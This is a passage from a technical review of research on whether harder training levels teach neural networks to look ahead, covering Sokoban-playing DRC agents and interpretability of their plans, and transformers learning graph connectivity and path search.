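| Board size | Information has further to travel through the network | Rearrange the walls on a board of fixed size |
| Input length | The network has more to read and keep track of | Add irrelevant squares or edges to short instances |
| Time of reward | Discounting makes a later reward count for less | Keep the number of moves before the reward equal |
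| Successes in training | The network has fewer rewarded episodes to learn from | Match the success rates of an untrained player |
| Forced moves | Small slips add up even where there is nothing to decide | Score the decisions separately |
| Time before a decision | A recurrent network can compute while it walks | Put the decision at the same time step |
| Amount of data | A longer episode contains more positions | Report both episodes and steps |

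Some of these quantities are easy to separate in artificial environments. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) lets the experimenter independently set the delay of a reward, the length of the sequence that earns it, the share of sequences that earn a reward and the greatest distance between two states. Its standard environment, for example, has 120 possible sequences of three states. At a reward density of 0.25, 30 of them earn a reward, and the experimenter can delay those rewards without changing which sequences earn them. In Sokoban, moving a box further from its target changes several of these quantities at once.

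Required look-ahead can still be changed almost by itself. The two mazes below differ only in the position of one wall. The player has 12 moves to reach the exit, `E`, and the route along the top takes all 12.

```
###########      ###########
#         #      #         #
# ####### #      # ####### #
#@#######E#      #@#######E#
# ####### #      # #########
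##       ##      #        ##
###########      ###########
```

The way down ends after one step in the left-hand maze and after nine in the right-hand one, so the required look-ahead, as Saparov and colleagues define it, is 1 on the left and 9 on the right. The two mazes have the same size, number of open squares, solution and time of reward. In both, one wrong step uses up moves that the player can't spare.

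Matching the number of successes in training takes more care. A player that moves in random directions would find the 12-move solution about once in 17 million attempts in either maze, far too rarely to learn from. A higher move limit would produce more successes, but the random player would lose more time in the longer dead end, so the success rates would no longer match. The experimenter can avoid both problems by letting the player choose only at the fork and then moving it along the corridor automatically. A random player then succeeds half the time in both mazes.

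A training set would need many such pairs, with corridors that twist differently in each maze and a lower corridor that sometimes leads to the exit from above. If the corridors always ran along the same squares, a network could learn to check those squares for a wall without tracing a route. Side pockets of random size would keep the network from picking the right branch by counting open squares.

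## Sokoban networks trained and tested on easier and harder levels

Sokoban experiments control difficulty less precisely than a matched pair of mazes would. Researchers generate levels at random and sort them by whether a trained network can solve them. Board size and the number of boxes stay the same, but solution length, required look-ahead and the rarity of the wall pattern may all change together. Most of this work uses one network design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019.

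### One move inside the DRC

At each time step, the DRC receives a picture of the board. Two convolutional layers turn the picture into a grid with one cell per square and 32 numbers in each cell. A convolutional layer computes a cell's new numbers from the cell and its neighbours. It uses the same weights everywhere, so a pattern the network learns to recognise in one corner of the board can also be recognised in the others.

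The grid then goes to a stack of ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a recurrent unit with a memory and learned "gates", which control how much old content to keep and how much new information to add. In a ConvLSTM, every square has its own small memory, which the layer updates using the 3×3 block of squares around it. DRC(3,3) has three such layers and runs the whole stack three times before picking a move. Each run is called a tick. The three layers have different weights, but every tick reuses them, so the network does nine rounds of computation per move with the weights of three layers. It also keeps its memory after the move and can continue from there at the next time step.

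The DRC also computes the average and maximum of each of the 32 numbers over the whole board and gives them to every square at the next tick, so that information can spread faster than one square at a time. After the last tick, an ordinary layer takes the whole grid as input, and the network outputs a probability for each move and a value estimate.

Nothing in this design is specific to planning, although its memory and its reuse of the same weights should make search easier to learn.

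### How Guez and colleagues sorted the levels

Boxoban's unfiltered set has 900,000 training levels and 100,000 test levels, all made by a random generator. To make the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1), which has one layer that runs once per move, and erased its memory at every time step. This weak network solved about 95% of unfiltered levels. They then generated new levels and kept only those it couldn't solve in ten attempts, which gave them 450,000 levels for training and 50,000 for testing. For the hard set, which is only for testing, they trained a DRC(3,3) on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%. They then took a separate batch of medium levels and kept the first 3,332 that this network also couldn't solve in ten attempts.

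If the ten attempts are independent, a level that the filtering network solves half the time has about a one in a thousand chance of passing the filter. A level it solves one time in ten still has a 35% chance, so this weak network could occasionally solve some medium levels.

The unfiltered set is easier on average, but it includes some hard levels. The weak network failed to solve about 5% of the set, so up to 45,000 of the 900,000 training levels may be as hard as the medium ones. The medium training set consists almost entirely of levels this hard.

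Each filter also selects for the weaknesses of its own network. The medium levels are ones that a network with no memory and one round of computation per move can't solve, in some cases perhaps only because the relevant squares are far apart. The hard levels are ones that a particular DRC(3,3) failed to solve. Other networks with the same layout are likely to share some of its weaknesses, but a different kind of solver may not. Guez and colleagues ran a hand-written tree search, guided by a small DRC(1,1), on the hard levels. It solved 94% of them in ten hours, while their best network alone solved 80% in under 48 minutes. Part of that difference comes from the extra time, and part may come from testing on levels that a DRC had failed.

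### Training on harder levels

Guez and colleagues report best solve rates of 99% on unfiltered levels, 95% on medium levels and 80% on hard levels, within two billion training steps (a step is one move by the agent). A DRC(3,3) trained on unfiltered levels reached 99%, while a DRC(9,1) trained on medium levels reached 80%, so these figures don't show how a single network's solve rate changes as the test levels get harder.

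After a billion steps of training directly on medium levels, DRC(3,3) solved 91.5% of medium test levels and DRC(9,1) solved 94%. Both networks do nine rounds of computation per move, but DRC(9,1) has separate weights for each round. It learned more slowly at first on both unfiltered and medium levels. On unfiltered levels it ended up doing about as well as DRC(3,3), so its extra weights made a clear difference only on medium levels.

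Networks trained on unfiltered levels do less well on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) and a ResNet on the unfiltered set and tested both on new levels. The ResNet has more than twice as many weights as the DRC(3,3), but it has no memory between moves.

| Training steps | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | ResNet, unfiltered | DRC(3,3), medium | ResNet, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 87.8% | 47.9% | 18.6% |
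| 500 million | 97.9% | 93.1% | 66.6% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 95.4% | 70.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 97.9% | 76.6% | 59.4% |

After a billion steps, this DRC(3,3) failed to solve about 30% of medium levels, compared with 8.5% for the one that Guez and colleagues trained on medium levels. Another billion steps on unfiltered levels did not close the gap. The two results come from different laboratories and slightly different test levels, but Taufeeque and colleagues found their DRC(3,3) learning curves compatible with the original ones.

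A network can therefore learn from medium levels even when it starts with random weights. The reward for each box probably helps, because a network can receive some reward on a level it doesn't finish. The higher score doesn't establish that the medium-trained network looks further ahead. That network trained for a billion steps on the same kind of level as those in the test, and it may just have learned better heuristics for the wall patterns that the filter selects.

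In the table, the DRC leads the ResNet after two billion steps by 1.4 percentage points on the easy, unfiltered levels and by 17 points on medium ones. Someone who tested only on unfiltered levels might conclude that memory between moves hardly matters in Sokoban.

### Fewer levels and more boxes

Guez and colleagues also varied the number of training levels without changing their difficulty. They trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 unfiltered levels, repeating the smaller sets many times. After training on 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, compared with 33.5 points lower for DRC(1,1). The larger network thus relied less on memorising, although its additional weights gave it more capacity to memorise.

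Networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels, although in ordinary supervised training a small set is usually easier to fit than a large one. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large, varied set acts as a natural curriculum, with some levels that a network can solve by luck early in training and others that are progressively harder. A network can memorise the solution to a level only if it sometimes solves that level during training, and a small set may lack the easier levels that would prepare it for the difficult ones.

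The model with N instances predicts that more variety makes search more worthwhile. If Guez and colleagues are right, variety also makes good policies easier to find, so a better result with 900,000 levels could come from either cause. They did not test their explanation by varying the mix of easy and hard levels while keeping the number of levels fixed.

Adding boxes at test time is another way to make levels harder. DRC(3,3) solved more than 90% of levels with seven boxes, 3.5 percentage points below its rate on levels with four. DRC(1,1)'s rate fell by 18.5 points. In a similar test, the rate for an earlier design that simulates future moves with a built-in model of the game fell by 34 points. The procedure DRC(3,3) learned clearly does not depend on having four boxes, though it may still handle most boxes one at a time.

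### Which levels benefit from thinking steps

Guez and colleagues tested five networks, all trained on unfiltered levels, and found that thinking steps raised the solve rate on medium levels by about 5%. Taufeeque and colleagues measured a similar gain of 4.7 percentage points from six thinking steps, with a slight decline beyond sixteen.

That average combines gains on some levels with losses on others. The network solved 6.9% of medium levels only with six thinking steps and 2.2% only without them. On another 19%, the thinking steps led to a solution that earned more reward, and on 5% to one that earned less. In one level where it earned less, the network placed a box and then had to walk back for the others, whereas without thinking steps it had taken the boxes in a more convenient order.

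Levels that need more thinking steps tend to have longer optimal solutions, and they tend to include an attractive early push that makes the puzzle unsolvable. On levels the network solved only when given six thinking steps, the network without those steps had put its first box on a target about four moves too early. In one example, where three boxes (A, B and C) matter, the network without thinking steps pushes C one square to the right, then moves A in a way that cuts B off from its target. With thinking steps, it puts A on its target first and leaves room for the other two.

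Bush and colleagues built 200 levels around this kind of mistake by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The small level below follows the same idea.

```
#########
#  ######
#@$.  $.#
#  ######
#  ######
#########
```

Pushing right puts the first box on a target and earns a reward at once, but it also blocks the corridor, so the player can never get behind the second box. The player must instead push the first box down, walk through the corridor to push the second box onto its target, and come back for the first, which takes 19 moves in all. Bush and colleagues' agent solved none of the 200 levels without thinking steps, but it solved the great majority with a few.

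Bush and colleagues also produced this improvement without giving the agent extra time, by editing its activations to add the pattern for pushing the first box out of the way or walking into the corridor. With suitable edits, the agent solved levels it otherwise failed. This is good evidence that thinking steps help by changing the plan, since supplying part of the plan directly has a similar effect.

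Taufeeque and colleagues solved the levels with A*, using each box's distance to the nearest target as the heuristic, and found little relation between the number of positions A* expanded and the number of thinking steps the network needed. Solution length better predicts how much the network benefits from extra steps. The effect also depends on network size. As DRC(3,3) gets more thinking steps, the additional levels it solves get longer. The smaller DRC(1,1) also solves more levels with extra steps, but those levels do not get longer.

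### When plans appear during training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. For each copy, they trained new probes to read the planned moves of the agent and the boxes, and counted how many more medium levels the copy solved with five thinking steps than without them. The probes' accuracy and the number of extra levels solved rose together, as did the amount by which the decoded plan improved during the thinking steps.

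Almost everything about a network improves early in training, so this correlation is not strong evidence that the plans cause the benefit. The edits to activations are better evidence. On levels with a short route and a long one, edits to the final layer made the agent walk the long way 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random patterns. Edits that made it push a box the long way succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1%.

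Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the benefit from thinking steps through much more training. Most of it appeared within the first 70 million training steps, and it grew slightly until about 200 million. After that it stayed constant on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. But without thinking steps, the network's solve rate on medium levels still rose from 48% at 100 million training steps to 77% at two billion. Most of its later progress therefore came from something that the benefit from thinking steps doesn't measure.

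Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network learns better heuristics for when it needs to think, at least on medium levels. Extra time from the experimenter would then be less useful, because the network already acts less hastily or gains time by pacing. A simpler explanation that may also contribute is that the network solves more medium levels unaided, which leaves fewer that extra thinking steps could help it solve. Neither explanation implies that the network looks ahead less.

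All of these networks trained on the unfiltered set, so look-ahead in Sokoban evidently does not require a training set of levels selected for difficulty. It emerges early, while the network still fails more than half of the medium levels. The small share of difficult levels in the unfiltered set may be enough to make look-ahead worthwhile, or ordinary levels may already reward it. Training again without the difficult levels would help decide between these possibilities.

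### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) studied the weights of a trained DRC(3,3) network and worked out much of the procedure it uses. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The values of one of these numbers across all the squares form a channel, so the network has 96 channels. Fifty-nine of these, which the researchers call path channels, record future movements. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the network is going to push a box right from that square.

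To test whether the path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what those channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute their values from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 41.3% when they erased only 37 path channels, chosen at random, and by 10.5% when they erased the 37 other channels, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

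The plan begins as short marks next to the boxes and targets. In each round of computation, the weights extend these marks by one square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The weights that continue a route in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it, so a route generally goes straight until something blocks it. When the path from a box meets the path from a target, the box has a complete route.

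Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. If a route runs into a wall, the same weights that extended it carry the negative values back along it, erasing the route from the dead end backwards. Another branch can then grow from an earlier square. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a 20×20 level by changing the negative values at one wall to positive ones. The blocked route then stayed in the network's plan and went straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped a route from being erased in 85% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 49% in the channels for the next ten moves or so.

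If two routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels inhibit each other, so a small difference in activation grows until only one route stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed these inhibitory connections, both routes stayed active. The connections had formed between 10 and 19 million steps into training, when it was less than 1% complete. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension weights, and most had a clear pattern of inhibition.

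This procedure may explain why the number of thinking steps tracks solution length more closely than it tracks A* effort. A long route takes more rounds to grow, even if it has few side branches. On a level with short routes, A* may still have to expand thousands of positions because the boxes can move in many different orders. The procedure extends each route on a map without going through those orders one by one.

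With its output adapted to larger boards, the network fails on zigzag corridors beyond 15×15. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the path channels, where the network stores its plan, fade as a route gets longer, until the plan stops growing. When they multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, the same network solved zigzags up to 25×25. So the original network already had a procedure that could plan longer routes, but its weights were only strong enough for the distances on a 10×10 board. Training on longer routes might strengthen those weights without producing a new kind of look-ahead. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers changed the weights by hand.

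Levels designed by people are harder for the network. With the adapted output, the network in the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues solved 221 of 486 levels that were no larger than its training boards, and 64 of 484 that were both wider and taller. It solved 87% of a collection made for children and none of the 50 levels in a collection named "Sokoban". The adapted output causes some of these failures, because it reproduces the network's moves imperfectly. Even so, solving 99% of randomly generated levels does not guarantee success on levels designed to be difficult.

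### Whether this is search

Bush and colleagues compared the agent's planning to a two-way search and saw it extend several routes at once. In some levels it planned an obvious route, then switched to a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. In others it changed which target each box should go to. The agent seems to be evaluating its plans, but the evidence consists of selected examples.

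In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that DRC(3,3) does not search, for two reasons. First, they found no relation with A* effort. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because the network could be searching with a different heuristic. Second, they could not find a separate value for each plan. A probe given the whole board could reproduce the network's value estimate almost perfectly, but probes given single squares did worse, and their outputs showed no pattern that matched rival plans. They think the whole-board probe was probably counting the squares the agent still had to visit.

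The later study of the weights supplied part of what had been missing by showing that rival routes exist side by side, at least briefly, and that the network selects between them by their strength. Taufeeque and colleagues now compare this strength to a value function, since it rises on routes that connect to a target and falls on those that hit a wall. They also call the network a mesa-optimizer and say that it settles whether such agents exist.

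One of their experiments shows a limit of the comparison. They started the network with two partly drawn routes from the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each had two squares left, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter. The step penalty makes the shorter route better in both cases, so strength does not measure how much reward a route will earn. This normally causes little trouble, because both routes start from nothing and the shorter one connects first.

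By the definition of search that Taufeeque and colleagues use, the DRC generates several plans but only partly evaluates them. It distinguishes routes that work from routes that don't, but it ranks the working ones mainly by how quickly and strongly they connect. Whether this counts as search depends on how much evaluation one requires. Either way, the evidence that the DRC has a plan that guides its behaviour is much firmer.

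The procedure explains how one box gets a route, but not how the network handles boxes that interfere with each other and have to move in a particular order, which is often what makes Sokoban hard. Taufeeque and colleagues say they cannot yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. In one level, the 2024 network kept putting two boxes on the same target in turn, removing one to make room for the other. Such failures were rare, so the network must have some way of coordinating boxes. Harder training may change this part of its look-ahead most.

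### The comparison that is missing

None of these four papers tests whether thinking steps help networks trained on harder levels more than networks trained on easier ones. Guez and colleagues trained DRCs separately on unfiltered and medium levels, but compared only their solve rates. The thinking-step results, the probes and the analysis of the weights all come from networks trained on unfiltered levels. Taufeeque and colleagues observed changes over time, but the difficulty of their training levels stayed the same, so those changes don't show the effect of harder training.

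The experiment would need two DRC(3,3) networks trained for the same number of steps, one on unfiltered levels and the other on medium levels. Both would be tested on the same new levels with zero to sixteen thinking steps. Comparing their raw gains from thinking would be misleading if their failure rates without it differed. After two billion training steps, Taufeeque and colleagues' network failed about 23% of medium levels, and six thinking steps reduced those failures by a fifth, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. If a medium-trained network failed 8.5% and thinking also reduced its failures by a fifth, it would gain only 1.7 points and seem to benefit much less.

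Comparing the share of failures that each network recovers would be fairer, though the failures that remain after medium training may be harder to recover. Levels like the blocked corridor would help, because their length can vary while the tempting mistake stays the same. Probes could then measure how early each network represents the correct route, and the path channels would show whether medium training lets the network hold longer routes or improves the order in which it moves the boxes.

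## Longer paths in graph tasks: algorithm or shortcut

Graph experiments come closer to the comparison that the Sokoban work lacks. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on two sets of random graphs, one of which left out every graph with a path too long for the network to follow. Only the network trained on this easier set learned a method that also worked on unfamiliar graphs. The network whose training set included the longer paths learned a shortcut, and a mathematical analysis of a simplified network suggests why.

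### How far attention reaches

The networks in these experiments are transformers, which take in a list of items, such as words or the nodes of a graph, and keep a row of numbers for each. In every layer, an operation called attention scores each item's row against every other row. Each item then receives a mixture of the other rows, weighted by those scores, and a small network usually processes each result separately. Attention can connect any two items in a single layer, whereas the convolutional layers in the DRC mostly connect neighbouring squares. But the fixed number of layers still limits how many consecutive steps the network can compute.

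The input in Ye and colleagues' task is a table called the adjacency matrix, A, with one row and one column for each of the graph's n nodes. An entry is 1 if its two nodes are linked or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. For every pair of nodes, the network must output whether any path connects them. A player at a fork needs the same kind of information, namely which branches lead to the target, although the network does not have to choose a move in this task.

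Powers of A show which nodes are connected by paths up to a given length. The entry of A² for nodes i and j is the sum of A_ik × A_kj over every intermediate node k, so it is above zero exactly when j is within two steps of i. A³ covers three steps, and so on. In a chain of four nodes, 1–2–3–4, the entry for nodes 1 and 4 is 0 in A and A², and 1 in A³. A network that computes a high enough power of A therefore has the right answer for every pair.

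To prove theorems, Ye and colleagues use a simplified transformer that contains only attention and appends each layer's output to its existing numbers. It starts with h = [I, A], where I is the identity matrix (1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere), and each layer appends

(1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) h

where W holds the layer's weights and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose that W is the identity matrix and that each node's row already marks every node within m steps. The product h hᵀ is positive for two nodes if their marked areas overlap, which can happen when they are up to 2m steps apart. Multiplying by h again lets each node copy the other's area, which extends m steps further. The reach therefore triples with every layer, and after L layers it is 3^L.

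Ye and colleagues also prove that this is the limit, at least for non-negative weights. For any such weights, the network fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1, where the diameter is the distance between the two most distant connected nodes. The proof has two cases. If the network ever links two unconnected nodes by mistake, one can build a graph that reproduces the mistake and also contains a path of 3^L + 1 steps. If it never does, the distance information travels grows by at most a factor of three per layer, so the network misses the connection between the two ends of such a path.

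The capacity is therefore 3 steps for one layer, 9 for two and 27 for three. In experiments, two-layer versions were more than 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer versions on pairs up to 27 steps apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances, although their weights were free to become negative. An ordinary two-layer transformer also reached its limit at 9. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* proves more generally that the number of layers needed for connectivity grows logarithmically. The exact figure is more useful to experimenters because it lets them separate training graphs within capacity from those beyond it.

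### Following links or counting them

Relabelling the nodes of a graph does not change which ones are connected, so a network has no reason to treat node 3 differently from node 7. Ye and colleagues prove that if every layer treats all nodes alike, each n×n block of its weights has the form

a·I + b·J

where J is a matrix filled with 1s, and a and b are numbers set by training. Networks that trained without this restriction came close to the same form on their own.

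In the first layer, the a term produces A·I·A, which is A², so it follows links from one node to the next. The b term produces A·J·A, whose entry for nodes i and j is d_i × d_j. Here d is a node's degree, which is its number of links plus one, because each node also counts as linked to itself. The product d_i × d_j is large whenever both nodes have many links, whether or not a path connects them.

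The main experiments used random graphs of 20 nodes in which each possible link is present with a probability of 8%. A node has 1.5 links on average, and about one node in five has none, so it can't be connected to anything. Nodes with several links usually belong to the same large cluster, so it is reasonable to guess that there is a path between any two of them.

The ordinary two-layer transformers trained on these graphs were almost perfect on new graphs from the same generator. Ye and colleagues then tested them on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, and the networks solved almost none. The ends of each chain are nine steps apart, which is exactly the capacity of two layers, so some setting of the weights could solve these graphs.

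This score is strict, since one mistake among the 190 pairs of nodes makes the whole graph count as wrong. But the networks also scored close to zero on graphs made of two separate groups of ten nodes, with a link between every two nodes in the same group. These graphs should have been trivial, because no path needs more than one step and the input matrix is already the correct output. A network that had learned to follow links would be unlikely to fail on them.

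A network that counts links would fail on both tests. In the two chains, 16 nodes have two links each and the four end nodes have one. Of the 120 pairs among those 16 nodes, 56 lie in the same chain and 64 in different chains, but a rule based on link counts has to give all 120 the same answer. More elaborate counts, such as how many links a node's neighbours have, don't help the network tell the chains apart, because the chains are identical.

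### Why long paths keep the shortcut alive

Whether b grows or shrinks during training depends on how it affects two groups of pairs. Let φ_ij be the probability that the network gives to nodes i and j being connected, and let D_ij be the amount by which its score for that pair rises when b increases slightly. The resulting change in the training error is proportional to the average, over training graphs, of

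Σ D_ij (unconnected pairs) − Σ D_ij · (1 − φ_ij)/φ_ij (connected pairs)

If this is positive, raising b makes the network worse, and training lowers b. If it is negative, training raises b.

Every unconnected pair has a weight of 1 in this sum. The weight of a connected pair falls as the network gives it a higher probability φ, from 9 at φ = 0.1 to 1 at φ = 0.5 and about 0.01 at φ = 0.99. Early in training, the network gives most connected pairs a low probability, so their weights are high and both a and b grow. In a one-layer example, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 training steps. Once the network handles the easy connected pairs, their weights fall close to zero, the unconnected pairs dominate the sum, and b shrinks.

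But when a connected pair is beyond capacity, following links gives it a score of zero however long training continues, so only the shortcut can raise its probability. At a probability of 0.01, the pair has a weight of 99 and outweighs 98 unconnected pairs if the D values are equal. A modest number of long paths can therefore keep training from removing the shortcut.

Short paths alone do not guarantee the opposite result, because the theorem also requires the unconnected pairs to outweigh the connected ones. The training set therefore needs graphs with separate parts. If a path joins every pair of nodes in a graph, "connected" is always the right answer, so the shortcut is never wrong. Training only on such graphs would create no pressure to reduce b, however short the paths were.

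### Training within capacity

Given this analysis, the remedy is to drop training graphs whose diameter exceeds 3^L. Ye and colleagues first tried this on simplified one-layer networks and eight-node graphs. When they trained only on graphs of diameter 3 or less, the part of the weights that follows links grew to nearly 100% of the weights' total squared size.

They then varied the diameter cut-off and tested the networks on pairs of short chains. Networks trained on diameters up to 2 solved chains of that length but not longer ones. Training on diameters up to 3 gave the best results overall, while networks trained on diameters up to 4 struggled even on the shorter chains. This is unusually direct evidence that harder training can help up to a network's capacity and hurt beyond it. The result also depended on how many links the graphs had. With the cut-off at 3, the method worked when the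 probability of each link was between about 0.10 and 0.32.

A small share of graphs beyond capacity in the training set did no damage. The networks were still perfect on two-chain graphs as long as the link-following part made up more than roughly 90% of the weights. Experimenters therefore don't need to filter the training set perfectly.

The remedy also worked on ordinary two-layer transformers. They trained on a billion 20-node graphs, each shown once, either with or without a limit of 9 on the diameter. With the limit, the networks learned to solve the two chains of ten nodes and did better on the two fully linked groups. Ye and colleagues plot these results but don't give final percentages. Their theorems cover only the simplified network, so their argument that ordinary transformers use the same mechanism rests on the two kinds of network behaving similarly.

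Familiarity with similar graphs is unlikely to explain the improvement on chains. In a 20-node graph with a diameter of ten or more, over half of the nodes lie on one path, so the limit removed some of the training graphs that most resembled the test chains.

Ye and colleagues found that adding layers did not fix the failure, although it should have worked too. Three layers have a capacity of 27, and no shortest path in a 20-node graph is longer than 19 steps, so every training graph is within capacity. They note that networks also need training graphs at the limit of their capacity, as the one-layer experiment with diameters up to 2 suggests. This only partly explains the result, because that one-layer network solved chains as long as the paths it had trained on, and random 20-node graphs sometimes contain nine-step paths. Such paths may be too rare to teach a deeper network to follow links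 that far.

### Star graphs and the revealed answer

An earlier failure on graphs has a different cause. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed the star-shaped graph task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* as a minimal test of look-ahead. The network reads the links in random order, followed by the start (the centre of the star) and the target (the end of one chain). It then writes the path one node at a time. The network could find the path easily by tracing the links back from the target, because every node except the centre has only one link leading inwards and there are no choices to make. It could then write the path in the opposite order. But transformers failed to learn the task, as did Mamba, a network design that does not use attention.

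Bachmann and Nagarajan trace the failure to the usual way of training language models, in which the network learns to predict each item from the correct items before it. When predicting the fourth node of a path, the network is given the correct third node, even if it would have predicted a different one. It only has to find the link that begins with the third node and copy the node at the other end. This rule doesn't use the target, and it works at every step except the first, because several links begin at the centre.

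They call this rule the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Following a chain outwards is correct after the first step, but the rule makes the rest of the answer useless for training. If the network had to produce the whole path without being shown any of it, training on every node would push it to trace the chain back from the target. Once it can predict the later nodes by copying, it has only one correct first node per graph to learn from, and that node doesn't show the steps needed to find it. When such a network writes a path on its own, it picks a chain at random and follows it to the end.

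Longer chains can make the failure harder to notice. In a star with five chains of five steps each, a network that guesses the first node and copies the rest predicts 84% of the nodes correctly during training but finds only 20% of the paths. If the chains have ten steps, it predicts 92% of the nodes correctly and still finds 20% of the paths. Most of the training signal added by the longer chains comes from steps that need no look-ahead.

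*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) shows that a network first learns to repeat the start node, then to put the target in the last position, which is the same in every example. It then learns the nodes in between by copying. Its choice of the first node after the start improves on the training graphs because the network memorises them, but stays at chance on new graphs.

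This diagnosis differs from the common criticism that a language model's small errors add up over a long answer, as they can in long Sokoban corridors. In those cases the network usually makes the right choice, so a separate program that detects mistakes and goes back could repair many of the answers. On star graphs, the network has no preference for the right chain, so a program that tried the chains one after another would be doing the search itself.

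Bachmann and Nagarajan partly solved the problem by hiding the correct earlier nodes and training the network to predict several future nodes at once. The network could then no longer copy from those nodes, and it solved the task in some settings. Asking for the path in reverse also avoids the problem, because each step from the target inwards is forced, but this removes the difficult choice, so the network doesn't learn to make it. Later experiments on star graphs used reinforcement learning, which scores the path that the network itself produces.

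### When the graph is stored in the weights

Networks can learn a version of the star task that looks harder. In the original, every example contains a new graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) use a single, very large star and never show the network the whole graph. In some training examples, the network is given a node and must output a neighbour, so that it memorises all the links. In others, it is given the end of a chain and must output the full path from the centre. The test uses chains whose paths never appeared in training, although their individual links did.

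Transformers and Mamba both succeeded on this task, even on stars much larger than the ones they had failed on when the graph was in the input. Training on each link in both directions was important for the large stars, because a network that learns "A leads to B" often can't produce A when given B. The path examples still ran only from the centre outwards, so the network had to make the difficult choice first.

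This is surprising if the network stores links like entries in a table. To choose the first node, it would have to look up the target's predecessor, then that node's predecessor, and so on to the centre. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the time needed to learn such a chain without guidance on the intermediate steps should grow exponentially with the number of lookups.

They found that the network represents each node by a row of numbers, and that training gives nodes close to each other in the graph similar rows, even if those nodes never appeared in the same example. They call this geometric memory. The network can then choose the first node by picking the centre's neighbour whose row is most similar to the target's. This single comparison replaces the series of lookups. They say it is unclear why training produces this arrangement, since a table of links would fit the data equally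 well.

During training, the network seems to have learned a good estimate of distance for one particular graph. With that estimate it has little need to examine later moves, so its success isn't evidence that it looks ahead when it chooses. The estimate can replace look-ahead only because the graph never changes, and it would be useless on a new graph with different links.

### Balancing the required look-ahead

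Saparov and colleagues returned to graphs that change with every example, but asked only for the next node on the way to the target, which leaves no later nodes to copy. Their small transformers had six layers and trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes. All links had a direction, and no graph contained a loop.

They compared three training sets. The first consisted of randomly generated graphs, which seldom require a look-ahead of more than 2 and almost never more than 6. Networks trained on this set did poorly on graphs that required a look-ahead of 5, because the set contained some examples of them but too few for training to favor a general method.

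The second set contained star graphs whose chains varied in number and length. Networks trained on it did reasonably well on the balanced graphs of the third set, though less well on ordinary random graphs. This supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's diagnosis, since star graphs became much easier to learn from when the training answer had no later steps. The comparison is inexact because the two research groups also used different network designs.

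To build the balanced set, Saparov and colleagues chose the required look-ahead, L, before drawing each graph. They then drew a chain of L links from the start to the target and at least one false chain of L or L + 1 links. These chains alone would contain cues that a network could use as shortcuts. For instance, the start would be the only node with no incoming link, and every other node would have exactly one. The researchers therefore added a chain leading into the start and more nodes with random links, then shuffled all the labels.

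Networks trained on the balanced set were nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph, at every look-ahead up to 20, the largest that fits into 41 nodes. When the researchers left look-aheads above 12 out of training, the network still succeeded at 13 and 14 but not beyond. Training behaved similarly when they rewrote the links as sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and the task as a search for the next step in a proof.

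To find out how the network chose, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention scores and measured the effect on the answer. They then altered parts of the input to see what information each important score depended on. In the method they identified, every node's row stores a set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer merges each node's set with the set of a node at its boundary, for all nodes at once, so the sets can double in size. For example, if node 1's set extends to node 3 and node 3's set extends to node 5, node 1's set extends to node 5 after the merge. They found an unbroken series of such merges along the path in almost all of the examples they examined, but not in an untrained network.

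This is a fairly pure form of look-ahead, since the network picks the next node by working out which branch leads to the target. It is less obviously a search through plans, because a set of reachable nodes doesn't record the moves that lead to them. The network also uses its layers less efficiently than it could. Six doublings would cover 64 nodes, more than any of these graphs contains, so training never required it to merge the largest sets available. That may be why the network trained on look-aheads up to 12 got no further than 14.

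These results do not conflict with *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, whose theorem shows that a particular six-layer construction can reach nine steps. The theorem leaves open whether a six-layer network could reach further.

### Larger graphs

Even with balanced training data, networks often failed to learn the task on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on balanced graphs with different maximum sizes, using 14 sets of random starting weights for each size. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that reached 99.5% accuracy in training fell almost to zero. A lack of layers is unlikely to explain this, because eight doublings, one per layer, would cover 256 nodes.

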